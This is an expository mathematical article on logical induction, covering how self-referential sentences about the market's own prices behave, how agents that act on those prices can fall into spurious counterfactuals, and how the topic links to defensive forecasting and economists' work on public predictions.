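# Logical induction when traders can influence what gets proven

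## How a logical inductor sets prices and who settles its bets

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proven or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the theory, treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market, where a growing list of proven theorems settles the bets.

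The uncertainty at issue comes from not having done a calculation. Someone may not know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, even though the definition of π already fixes the digit and a computer could work it out. Garrabrant and colleagues call this logical uncertainty. They call uncertainty that has to be settled by observation, such as how an unseen coin landed, empirical. They note that most practical situations mix the two. A person watching a computer run a known program may be unsure of the output because the input is hidden, or because nobody has yet worked out what the program does with that input.

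Ordinary probability theory allows uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Under one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that it is a 7, because a true statement follows from anything. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, without having calculated any decimal places. This objection goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Several later authors proposed suspending the law until someone has proven the implication, but that leaves open what the probability should be in the meantime.

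The classical defence of the probability laws has the same problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks the laws can fall victim to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is implausibly strong, because a bookie can exploit a bettor by knowing just one logical fact that the bettor does not. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the test but require the betting strategy to come from a reasonably fast program. A reasoner fails only if such a strategy makes unlimited profit at limited risk, so it can lose a finite amount to better-informed bettors and still pass.

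### Prices, reports and plausible worlds

In the market picture, every sentence φ of a formal language has a share worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. On each day n, the market quotes a price Pₙ(φ) for every sentence φ, a rational number between 0 and 1, and must buy or sell at that price. Formally, a market is the whole sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, …, which a program must be able to compute.

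A logical inductor sets explicit prices for each day, which separates what a reasoner already believes from what the reasoner could still work out. For example, almost everyone knows that 1+1 is even, but it takes a moment to tell whether a long sum 1+1+1+…+1 is even, because one has to count the ones.

In logical induction, the deductive process settles the bets. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing it as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains everything proven by day n. In their standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. When it settles bets, the deductive process is called the *judge*, and the sentences in Dₙ are called its reports.

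On any given day most sentences are still open, so a trader's shares have no single agreed value. The theory deals with this by valuing them in many ways at once. A *world* W assigns true (1) or false (0) to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it passes two tests:

- it respects the logical connectives, so that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ both are, and likewise for "or", "not" and the rest;
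- it makes every sentence in Dₙ true.

PC(Dₙ) denotes the set of such worlds, where PC stands for "propositionally consistent". A plausible world can be mathematically impossible. For example, until the judge reports something relevant, a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both 3 and 7 remains plausible, because the logical connectives alone do not rule it out. Each report can rule out more worlds, and because the sets Dₙ only grow, a world that has been ruled out stays ruled out. If the reports eventually rule out all the worlds inconsistent with a theory Γ, and no others, the judge is *complete* for Γ.

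### Traders and exploitation

A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. Each strategy specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day. The function must be continuous, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. Continuity ensures that the market can always set prices at which a given trader can gain almost nothing from the day's trades, even when a sentence refers to its own price.

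In symbols, a strategy for day n has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Each bracket means "one share of this sentence, bought at today's price", and the coefficient ξ is the number of shares, negative for a sale. A trader who buys three shares of φ at 40 cents and sells two shares of ψ at 30 cents pays $1.20 and receives $0.60, and so holds −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. The value of the holding in a given world is found by replacing each true sentence with 1 and each false one with 0. It is worth $2.40 if φ is true and ψ is false, and −$2.60 if φ is false and ψ is true.

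Some trades make a profit without a proof or disproof to settle them. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and its double negation, "not not φ", costs 50. One of the paper's sample strategies buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one. That number equals the price gap in dollars, here 0.1. The two sentences have the same truth value in every world that respects the logical connectives, so the trader makes one cent whether φ is true or false.

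To decide whether a trader beats the market, one adds up all its trades to date and values the total in every world plausible on that day. Doing this for every day gives one large set of numbers:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }.

The trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. The trader's plausible losses then never exceed some fixed amount, while its plausible gains have no limit.

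A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to D. Such a market is called a *logical inductor* over D. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) remark in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shortened account of the same theory, that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit on the traders would allow inductors that need less computation but are less capable.

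The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that for any deductive process there is a computable logical inductor over it. The proof constructs one by simulating an ever larger group of traders and choosing prices that the group cannot beat.

### Two worked trades

Suppose a judge is complete for Peano arithmetic and a market prices the sentence φ, "1+1=2", at 50 cents every day forever. After n days, a trader who buys one share of φ a day has spent n/2 dollars and owns n shares, a holding of −n/2 + n·φ. This holding is worth n/2 dollars in a world where φ is true and −n/2 dollars in a world where φ is false.

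Let t be the first day on which the judge's reports include "1+1=2", and suppose earlier reports do not imply it. Before day t, worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where it is false are both plausible. From day t on, only worlds where it is true remain plausible. With t = 100, the figures are as follows.

| Day | Has the judge reported "1+1=2"? | Worth if true (dollars) | Worth if false (dollars) |
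|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 99 | No | +49.50 | −49.50 |
| 100 | Yes | +50.00 | No longer plausible |
| 1,000 | Yes | +500.00 | No longer plausible |

The lowest number that ever enters the set is −49.50, or −(t−1)/2 in general, and there is no highest number. The trader therefore exploits the market, so a market that keeps this price forever is not a logical inductor over this judge.

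The optimistic valuation, a profit of 50 cents per share, is in the set from the first day and grows without limit whether or not the judge ever reports on the sentence. The report matters because it ends the pessimistic valuation. Without the report, the worst plausible loss would grow by 50 cents a day and the set would have no lower bound, so the same purchases at the same prices would not count as exploitation.

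The second trade shows that the judge may never settle any of the sentences a trader has bought. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of 5 dollars. The trader's holding is −5 + 10φ + 10ψ, which is worth −5 dollars if both sentences are false, 5 dollars if exactly one is true and 15 dollars if both are true.

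Then the judge reports "φ or ψ". This rules out the worlds in which both sentences are false, so the holding is worth at least 5 dollars in every remaining world. The trader's worst plausible position has improved by 10 dollars, even though neither φ nor ψ will ever be reported and no share will ever pay out. If the market keeps its prices and the trader repeats the purchase daily, the guaranteed gain after the report is at least 5 dollars for each day of trading, so the trader exploits the market.

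The market mistakenly sold one share of each sentence for a combined 50 cents, when the pair is certain to be worth at least a dollar. If ψ had been the negation of φ, the trader would have been 5 dollars ahead from the first day without any report from the judge, because every plausible world makes exactly one of the two true. For most pairs of sentences, though, the link is a mathematical fact that affects a trader's worth only once the judge's reports imply it.

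The judge settles bets by ruling out possible worlds in which traders would have lost or won. The image of a bookmaker paying out on winning tickets, which Garrabrant and colleagues offer as an illustration but call incomplete, is therefore a little misleading.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion alone. The six that matter most here all assume a judge that is complete for a consistent theory Γ.

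- **Convergence:** the price of every sentence φ settles down to a limit, P∞(φ).
- **Coherence in the limit:** the limiting prices obey the laws of probability over the worlds consistent with Γ.
- **Early belief in provable patterns:** if a fast program can list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are.
- **Calibration:** if the market repeatedly prices decidable sentences from such a list between a and b, and their frequency of truth settles, it settles between a and b.
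- **Non-dogmatism:** the limiting price of φ is below 1 unless Γ proves φ, and above 0 unless Γ refutes it.
- **Closure under conditioning:** the prices conditional on a sentence ψ, roughly Pₙ(φ and ψ)/Pₙ(ψ), form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added as an axiom.

The third guarantee covers claims that are quick to write down but slow to prove. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program to the end proves the claim "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", but the judge may not confirm it until long after day n. A logical inductor nonetheless comes to price the nth claim near one dollar by day n.

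The argument is another trade. Suppose the price of the nth claim on day n fell below 95 cents again and again. A trader could wait for such a day, buy one share, and hold it until the judge's reports make it worth a dollar in every plausible world. That yields at least 5 cents. The trader then looks for the next cheap claim and does it again, never with more than a dollar at stake. Infinitely many such days would mean unlimited profit, which the criterion rules out. (The full proof uses a continuous version of this strategy.)

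Convergence depends on a different kind of trade. If the price of a sentence swung forever between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share low and sell it high. The trader would make this profit in every world without waiting for a report, whereas the trader in slow-program claims has to wait because only the judge can free the dollar for the next purchase.

These guarantees are long-run. A theorem in the paper shows that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, even if every price is set to zero on day 23. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Applying the theory to a particular reasoner on a particular day is therefore an extrapolation.

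The main theorem takes a deductive process as given and then constructs prices to suit it, which assumes that the prices don't affect the process. This is harmless when theorems are listed by length of proof, because no price changes how many characters a proof needs. It is less obviously harmless for the community of mathematicians with their database. They might look at the market and work first on the conjectures it rates as likely, or leave alone a sentence that already trades at 99 cents. A trader holding a large position might pay to have one theorem proven early and another late. In the first worked trade, everything depended on the day t, which was fixed by the deductive process. If prices can influence that process, it is an open question what happens to the theorem's guarantees.

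## Sentences about the market's own prices

Prices can affect which sentences are provable even when the judge ignores the market. For example, a judge might list the theorems of Peano arithmetic by length of proof. Arithmetic can describe any computer program, including the one that computes the market's prices, so some theorems on the list concern those prices. If the price of φ on day 7 was below 50 cents, a step-by-step record of the program's run proves that it was. This judge would list the same theorems if nobody traded, so the theorem that a logical inductor exists applies to it without change. Sentences whose truth depends on their own price are the difficult ones.

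### The paradoxical sentence

Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a sentence χ that amounts to "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents". It resembles the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". Since prices change daily, the exact version refers to the price on a particular day, so χₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.5. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence for every n. Each one is true or false as a matter of arithmetic, and the judge eventually reports which, though perhaps long after day n, because the market program is slow.

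Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. At 40 cents, the sentence is true and the trader makes 60 cents by buying. At 50 cents, the sentence is false and the trader makes 50 cents by selling. The trader makes at least 50 cents at any price. If the trader waited for the judge to settle each trade before making the next, it would exploit every market, and there would be no logical inductors.

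The definition of a trader excludes this one because its order jumps at 50 cents from buying one share to selling one. A continuous imitation's order has to pass through zero. The imitation might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and scale its order evenly in between. At 50 cents it trades nothing, so the market can quote that price and lose nothing to it. Narrowing the band to, say, a millionth of a cent makes the imitation closer, but there is still a price inside the band at which it does not trade. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as finite precision, meaning that for each trader, some small shift in prices does not change its behaviour.

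When a trader deals in many sentences at once, and its order for each depends on the prices of all the others, showing that such prices exist takes a fixed-point theorem. The proof uses a rule that turns one list of prices into another. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the trader's orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost a full dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit in any world. The published algorithm searches for a rational approximation to these prices, at which the trades of day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, so the total gain by any day is less than a dollar.

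This argument does not depend on what the sentences mean. The bound holds for every assignment of true and false, including whichever one the prices bring about. Logical inductors therefore exist even when sentences refer to the market's own prices, but the argument does not determine where the price of χₙ ends up.

### Why the price approaches the threshold

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem they call Paradox Resistance. It assumes that the judge is complete for a consistent theory Γ, and that Γ can describe computations. Suppose p is a rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1, and each sentence χₙ is provably equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < p". Then the price Pₙ(χₙ) tends to p as n grows.

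The proof uses a more general result about bundles of cash and shares. The amounts in a bundle may vary continuously with the prices if they stay bounded and a fast program can write down their formula. If the nth bundle is worth b in every world consistent with Γ, its market price on day n tends to b as n grows. The same kind of trade that enforces early belief in provable patterns enforces this.

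Let Lₙ equal 0 when the price of χₙ is at least p, equal 1 when the price is at least 1/n below p, and vary linearly in between. The bundle Lₙ·(1 − χₙ) is worth 0 in every consistent world, because Lₙ is 0 if the price is at least p, and if the price is below p, χₙ is true and so 1 − χₙ is 0. The bundle's market price, Lₙ·(1 − Pₙ(χₙ)), must therefore tend to 0.

Suppose the price of χₙ kept returning to p − ε or lower, for some fixed ε > 0. Once 1/n is smaller than ε, Lₙ equals 1 on those days and the bundle's market price is at least 1 − p + ε. But the bundle's price must tend to 0, so the price of χₙ cannot keep returning there. The same argument with the bundle Hₙ·χₙ, where Hₙ switches on above p instead of below it, shows that the price of χₙ cannot keep returning to p + ε or higher.

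The price cannot stay at exactly p, because the sentence would then be false and a seller would collect p dollars a share, day after day. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the price comes so close to p that efficient traders cannot tell which side it will fall on. They compare this to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at ten the next morning, the person will give this same claim a probability below 80%. The claim becomes false if the person grows confident that it is true, and true if they grow confident that it is false. Their estimate therefore hovers so close to 80% that they cannot predict the scanner's reading.

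Sentences of this kind also limit how far a logical inductor can trust its own later prices. For an ordinary sentence, today's price conditional on a later price above p is, roughly, at least p. But some sentences are true exactly when their price on some later day is below 50 cents. If the later price of such a sentence is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so its price today conditional on that should be near 0. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove self-trust only for a blurred condition that switches on gradually as the later price passes the threshold. Conditional on a later price extremely close to 50 cents, the sentence's price today is roughly 50 cents.

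### What the paradox costs in accuracy

A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is its squared error, the square of the difference between the price and the truth value (1 or 0). With the threshold at one half, the price of χₙ tends to 0.5, so even as the market learns, the squared error tends to 0.25 rather than 0, whether χₙ is true or false.

No other pricing rule could do better. A price q below 0.5 makes the sentence true, so the error is (1 − q)², which is more than 0.25. A price of 0.5 or above makes it false, so the error is q², which is at least 0.25. But anyone who can compute the day-n price precisely enough knows for certain whether χₙ is true. The market itself prices χₙ near 0 or 1 on much later days, once the judge has reported on it.

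With other thresholds, accuracy conflicts with the criterion. If the threshold is 80 cents and a market quotes 79 cents every day, every sentence is true and the squared error is 0.21², or about 0.044. A logical inductor cannot keep quoting 79 cents, because a trader would buy at that price and make 21 cents each time. Its price approaches 80 cents, so its error is about 0.04 on true sentences and 0.64 on false ones, which averages 0.16 if 80% of the sentences are true. The exploitable market's error is little more than a quarter of that. But when prices cannot affect which sentences are true, a forecaster who always quotes the same price gets the lowest average error by quoting the fraction of sentences that are true, which also leaves traders no bias to exploit.

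The prices are still calibrated in a loose sense. If the frequency of truth among the χₙ converges, it converges to p. If it doesn't converge, Garrabrant and colleagues guarantee only that it comes arbitrarily close to p infinitely often. This allows long runs of true sentences followed by long runs of false ones, as long as efficient traders cannot predict them. But if we count only days spaced far enough apart that a computer can determine whether each chosen day's sentence is true before the next chosen day, their theorem on unbiasedness from feedback implies that the frequency of truth on those days converges to p.

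### The self-fulfilling sentence

Reversing the inequality gives a sentence σₙ that is true exactly when Pₙ(σₙ) > 0.5. The table shows the winning trade and its profit per share for both σₙ and the paradoxical sentence at several prices.

| Price | Paradoxical sentence χₙ | Winning trade | Self-fulfilling sentence σₙ | Winning trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | True | Buy, +$0.80 | False | Sell, +$0.20 |
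| $0.49 | True | Buy, +$0.51 | False | Sell, +$0.49 |
| $0.50 | False | Sell, +$0.50 | False | Sell, +$0.50 |
| $0.51 | False | Sell, +$0.51 | True | Buy, +$0.49 |
| $0.80 | False | Sell, +$0.80 | True | Buy, +$0.20 |

Winning trades push the price of χₙ back towards 50 cents, but they push the price of σₙ away from 50 cents. The profit from trading σₙ shrinks to nothing as its price nears $0 or $1.

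The proof of Paradox Resistance can be adapted to σₙ, and the adaptation below is derived here from the published theorems. Let Hₙ and Lₙ be the same gradual switches as before, with the threshold at 0.5. If the price is above 0.5, σₙ is true, so the bundle Hₙ·(1 − σₙ) is worth 0 in every consistent world. Its market price, Hₙ·(1 − Pₙ(σₙ)), must therefore tend to 0. If the price of σₙ is at least 0.5 + ε on infinitely many days, Hₙ eventually equals 1 on those days, so the price on those days tends to 1. By the same reasoning applied to Lₙ·σₙ, the price tends to 0 along any infinite set of days on which it is at most 0.5 − ε. The only possible limit points of the prices are therefore 0, 0.5 and 1, so a logical inductor can price σₙ at 0.7, for example, on only finitely many days.

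The criterion does not choose between 0 and 1. To see this, take any logical inductor Q over the judge and build a new market P that copies Q except for one sentence a day. On day n, P quotes σₙ at Q's price or at 60 cents, whichever is higher. Here σₙ refers to P's own price. (A program can refer to its own text by the same technique that lets a sentence refer to itself.) Three steps show that P is also a logical inductor:

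- P's price for σₙ is always above 50 cents, so every σₙ is true, and running the program proves it.
- A fast program can list these theorems, so by early belief in provable patterns, Q's own price for σₙ on day n tends to 1.
- From some day on, Q's price is always above 60 cents, the floor has no further effect, and P and Q agree. Changing the prices on finitely many days preserves the criterion.

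In this market, every σₙ is true and its price tends to 1. If a ceiling of 40 cents replaces the floor, every σₙ is false and its price tends to 0. Applying the floor on some days and the ceiling on others can make the sentences true or false in any pattern that a fast program can compute.

One half is harder to reach. If the price is exactly 50 cents every day, every σₙ is false and sellers profit. If it is always slightly higher, every σₙ is true and buyers profit. To stay near one half, the price would have to move above and below it in a pattern that no efficient trader could predict. The derivation does not rule this out, but the construction with floors and ceilings does not produce an example.

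The choice depends partly on the market's design and not on evidence, since before the price is set there is no separate fact about σₙ for the market to discover. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point but allows several. If the only trader sells below 50 cents, buys above it and shifts evenly from selling to buying as the price rises, there are three fixed points: 0, 50 cents and 1 dollar. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues goes through the possible price lists in a fixed order and takes the first that is good enough, so the order can matter. The weights of the simulated traders can matter too, because the algorithm scales down the trades of those later in its list. A rule such as the 60-cent floor can decide the outcome even though it has no effect after some day, and traders with enough money might push the price over the threshold.

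The candidates differ in accuracy. The squared error tends to 0 if the price goes to 0 or 1, and to 0.25 if it stays near one half.

### Agents that act on the prices

Sentences about the market's own prices arise when an agent consults a logical inductor before acting. For example, the agent might be a program that outputs "left" or "right" each day. The market can then price the sentence "the agent goes left on day n", because it is a claim about a program's output.

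Suppose an agent goes left exactly when the market's price for the sentence "the agent goes left" is below 50 cents. The sentence is paradoxical, so its price tends to 50 cents, and the frequency of left turns comes arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often. If the threshold is p, the price tends to p and the frequency comes arbitrarily close to p infinitely often. An agent can use this method in place of a coin by predicting its own action and doing the opposite. The resulting sequence looks random only to efficient traders, and it may include very long runs of left turns.

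An agent that tries to win can get stuck on the worse action. Suppose that going left always wins, while going right wins half the time, unpredictably. The agent compares the price of winning conditional on going left with the price of winning conditional on going right, and takes the action with the higher price. If the first price is near 0 and the second is near one half, the agent goes right, and it may do so forever. A trader who bets on winning given left then gets the stake back every time, because the agent never goes left, so nobody profits by correcting the mistake. A false belief like this about an action not taken is called a spurious counterfactual. Like a high price for σₙ, it helps create the conditions under which it persists.

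The conditional price of "win" given "left" is the price of "left and win" divided by the price of "left". If the agent never goes left, both prices tend to 0, and the guarantees on each price do not constrain their ratio.

The usual remedy is to force some exploration. The agent goes left whenever the price of "left" is below a small number ε, goes right whenever the price of "right" is below ε, and otherwise takes the option with the better conditional price. This keeps the price of "left" near ε or above, so it can no longer tend to 0. Since going left provably wins, the prices of "left and win" and "left" converge, and their ratio, the conditional price of winning given "left", tends to 1. The agent therefore comes to prefer left, and the price of "right" settles at ε for the same reason that a paradoxical sentence's price settles at its threshold. With ε at 1%, the agent goes right on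 about 1% of days and loses on half of those, so it wins about 99.5% of the time instead of always.

A variant of this agent estimates the probability that it went left, given that it won, and goes left with that probability. If it goes left a fraction q of the time, it wins q + (1 − q)/2 of the time, and left turns make up 2q/(1 + q) of its wins. Starting from one half, repeating this update would give two thirds, then four fifths, and so on. Today's prices already include a prediction of today's action, so the agent does not have to go through these values one day at a time. The prediction and the action agree only where q = 2q/(1 + q), which happens at 0 and 1. Exploration rules out 0, and the agent ends up going left on all but about a fraction ε of days, as before.

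Shrinking ε towards 0, so that the agent's losses from exploring disappear, fails at every rate a fast program can compute. Suppose ε is 1/n on day n, and look only at days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A wealthy trader can hold the price of "left" just above 1/n on those days by buying it. If it buys one share each time and the agent never goes left, it loses about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, a dollar in all. Another trader can hold the price of winning given left near 0 at no cost, because the condition never holds. The exploration rule then never takes effect on those days, and the agent always goes right on them, even though traders who bet against these two can make only a limited profit. To avoid this, the agent has to explore infinitely often within every infinite set of days that a fast program can pick out, which it can do while exploring on a smaller and smaller share of days overall.

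## What forecasting theory guarantees when outcomes react to forecasts

The truth of a paradoxical sentence depends on its own price through arithmetic alone. Since the 1980s, statisticians have studied a harsher case, in which an opponent reads each forecast and then chooses the outcome to discredit it.

In each round of the game, a forecaster announces a probability p that it will snow that day. The opponent, usually called Nature or Reality, sees p and then decides whether it snows. The outcome y is 1 if it snows and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster learns y before the next round.

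The theory uses calibration as its standard because a forecaster cannot expect to be right every day. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) defines calibration using the sum of the errors y − p (outcome minus forecast) on the days when the forecast fell in a given range, divided by the total number of days so far. The forecaster is calibrated if this quotient tends to 0 for every range of probabilities.

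### An opponent who sees the forecast

In 1985, Oakes and Dawid each showed that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated against every opponent. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) describes the opponent they used, which makes a day snowy if and only if the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. A paradoxical sentence with a threshold of one half follows the same rule, since it is true if and only if its assigned probability is below 50%.

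The forecaster cannot make the errors for both ranges tend to 0, even if it knows the opponent's rule in advance. It snowed on every day with a forecast below 50%, so each of those days adds more than 0.5 to the total error for the lower range. It stayed dry on every other day, so each of those adds at least 0.5 to the total error for the upper range, in the opposite direction. One of the two groups contains at least half the days, so at any time at least one range has an error of 0.25 or more, averaged over all days so far.

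Schervish added in the same year that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many sequences of outcomes. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* proves the stronger result that, in a topological sense of "typical", each system fails on typical sequences, and no computable system succeeds on a typical sequence. This is compatible with Dawid's earlier proof that a Bayesian forecaster is certain of its own calibration. The forecaster's prior gives the sequences on which it fails a total probability of zero, and a set of sequences can be topologically large and still have probability zero.

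The failure depends on a sharp cutoff at 50%. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) considers a forecaster who announces 50% on odd days and 50% minus 1/n on each even day n. The opponent responds by making odd days dry and even days snowy. It snows half the time and the forecasts approach 50%, so the forecaster is calibrated over the range from 40% to 60%. Over the range "below 50%", the forecaster does as badly as ever, because it snows on all those days. A checker can find fault with these forecasts only by distinguishing 50% from numbers arbitrarily close to it.

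A logical inductor can set prices deterministically and still have a calibration guarantee because the price ranges in Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem have soft edges. A sentence priced near the edge of a range counts only in part, with a weight that changes continuously with the price. Every paradoxical sentence priced below 50 cents is true, so the theorem would be false if the weights for that range added up to infinity. The weights must therefore have a finite total, even though the price goes below 50 cents again and again, because it goes below by so little.

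### Keeping the exact forecast hidden

*On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) describes how Foster and Vohra got around the impossibility in 1998 by letting the forecaster randomise. Each day the forecaster chooses a probability distribution over possible forecasts and draws a forecast from it. The opponent may know the distribution but must fix the outcome before the draw.

Suppose the forecaster will announce either 49% or 51%, with equal probability. The opponent wants it to snow on the 49% days and not on the 51% days, but cannot arrange this without knowing which number the forecaster will announce. So in the long run it snows about equally often on both kinds of day. If that shared frequency drifts away from 50%, the forecaster can move both numbers towards it.

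Very little randomness is enough. The 2008 paper on Oakes' example describes "almost deterministic" methods, which calculate a single forecast and then randomly round it by a small amount. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) calls such a method δ-deterministic if all the forecasts it might announce on a given day lie within a ball of radius δ.

Randomizing the forecasts doesn't protect the forecaster if the opponent can see the drawn forecast before choosing the outcome. The count above used only the announced forecasts, so it still applies when they are chosen at random. A judge who reads published market prices before acting is such an opponent, so adding random noise to the prices before publication would not help.

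Randomising also has a computational limit. The forecasts must be calibrated both over all days and over subsets that a checking rule selects, such as "days after two snowfalls on which the forecast was below 40%". *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* shows that the guarantee fails when the checks include every computationally efficient rule based on outcomes and forecasts.

### Defensive forecasting

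The other approach keeps the forecasts deterministic and public but restricts the tests. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) turns each test into a gambler, called Skeptic, who tries to get rich by betting against the forecasts. Before the forecast, Skeptic states how many shares S(p) he would buy at each possible price p, with negative numbers for sales. The only restriction is that S must be continuous. The forecaster then announces p, Reality chooses the outcome y, and Skeptic gains S(p)·(y − p).

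The forecaster can then prevent Skeptic from gaining anything:

- If S(1) is zero or more, the forecaster announces 1. Skeptic buys at a full dollar, so he cannot profit.
- Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, the forecaster announces 0. Skeptic sells for nothing, so again he cannot profit.
- In the remaining case S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Being continuous, it equals zero somewhere in between, and the forecaster announces that price. Skeptic trades nothing.

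This holds whatever Reality does, so Skeptic's capital never grows even if Reality is Oakes's opponent. According to a lemma of Takemura's in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, the forecaster only needs Skeptic to disclose his strategy one round at a time.

To achieve calibration, the forecaster imagines a Skeptic who would profit from miscalibrated forecasts. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) uses a Skeptic who bets that past errors will continue. In a simple version, let A be the sum of all past errors y − p (outcome minus forecast), and let B be the same sum with each error multiplied by its forecast. At price p, the Skeptic orders A + B·p shares. The table applies this method against Oakes's opponent, starting with a forecast of 0.5.

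| Round | Skeptic's order at price p | Forecast | Outcome | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.5 − 0.25p | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 − 0.25p | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| 4 | −0.5 − 1.25p | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.25 |

In round 5, Skeptic orders 0.5 − 1.25p shares at price p. He would buy half a share at a price of 0 and sell three quarters of a share at a price of 1. His order is zero at p = 0.4, so the forecaster announces 40%. The opponent then makes it snow, but Skeptic gains nothing because he bought no shares.

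Keeping Skeptic from gaining limits the forecaster's accumulated errors, which are measured by A² + B². Each round adds twice Skeptic's gain, which is never positive, plus (1 + p²)(y − p)², which is at most 2. In round 5 the total goes from 1.81 to 2.23 with snow, and would have gone to 2.00 without. After T rounds it is at most 2T, so the average error is at most √(2/T), or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds.

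The choice of tests matters. If Skeptic looks only at A, Perdomo and Recht's method reduces to predicting whatever happened last time. Against Oakes's opponent, such a forecaster would announce 0, 1, 0, 1 while the outcomes were 1, 0, 1, 0. The average forecast would equal the frequency of snow, but every forecast would be as wrong as possible. Adding tests that focus on particular ranges of p prevents this and gives calibration over ranges with soft edges.

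Finding a price at which Skeptic trades nothing corresponds to the fixed-point step in which a logical inductor sets its prices. For one sentence, that step is the three-case rule above. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proves the counterpart for many sentences at once, a theorem about outcomes with many components. It shows that the forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital from ever rising if Skeptic's strategy is continuous. Logical induction replaces the single Skeptic with a growing collection of simulated traders, and Reality with a judge. Reality has to announce the outcome at the end of every round, whereas a judge may take years to report on a sentence or never do so.

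In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) derives the randomised escape from the continuous one by averaging Skeptic's orders over nearby prices. Suppose Skeptic's order jumps at 50% from buying one share to selling one. The averaged order changes continuously, so it must be zero at some price. If the forecaster draws a number at random from around that price, the original Skeptic buys about as often as he sells. Vovk shows that with finitely many outcomes the forecaster never needs to randomise over more forecasts than there are outcomes, so two are enough for snow or no snow.

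### Public predictions as fixed points

Economists studied this problem much earlier. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that falsify it. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to counter his argument, and Herbert Simon did the same for election forecasts that year.

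Suppose an economist publishes a forecast P for the price of wheat, farmers respond by changing how much they plant, and the price turns out to be 9 − P/2 dollars. A forecast of 4 dollars leads to a price of 7, but a forecast of 6 leads to a price of 6, so it is correct. In general, a correct public forecast exists if the price stays within finite limits and is a continuous function of the forecast.

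The argument requires that the reaction be continuous and that the forecaster know it, and both assumptions are open to doubt. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) collects cases where continuity fails. For example, a candidate's share of the vote in a town with ten voters can take only eleven values, and shoppers may buy much less of a product at $40 than at $39.99. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and so may never find the fixed point even where one exists. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

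Grunberg and Modigliani also considered people who want the forecast to fail. They compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first, and agreed that correct public prediction is then impossible. They did not think the case was important in practice, but Harel does, and suggests that firms under a price cap might produce less than the official forecast to discredit the cap.

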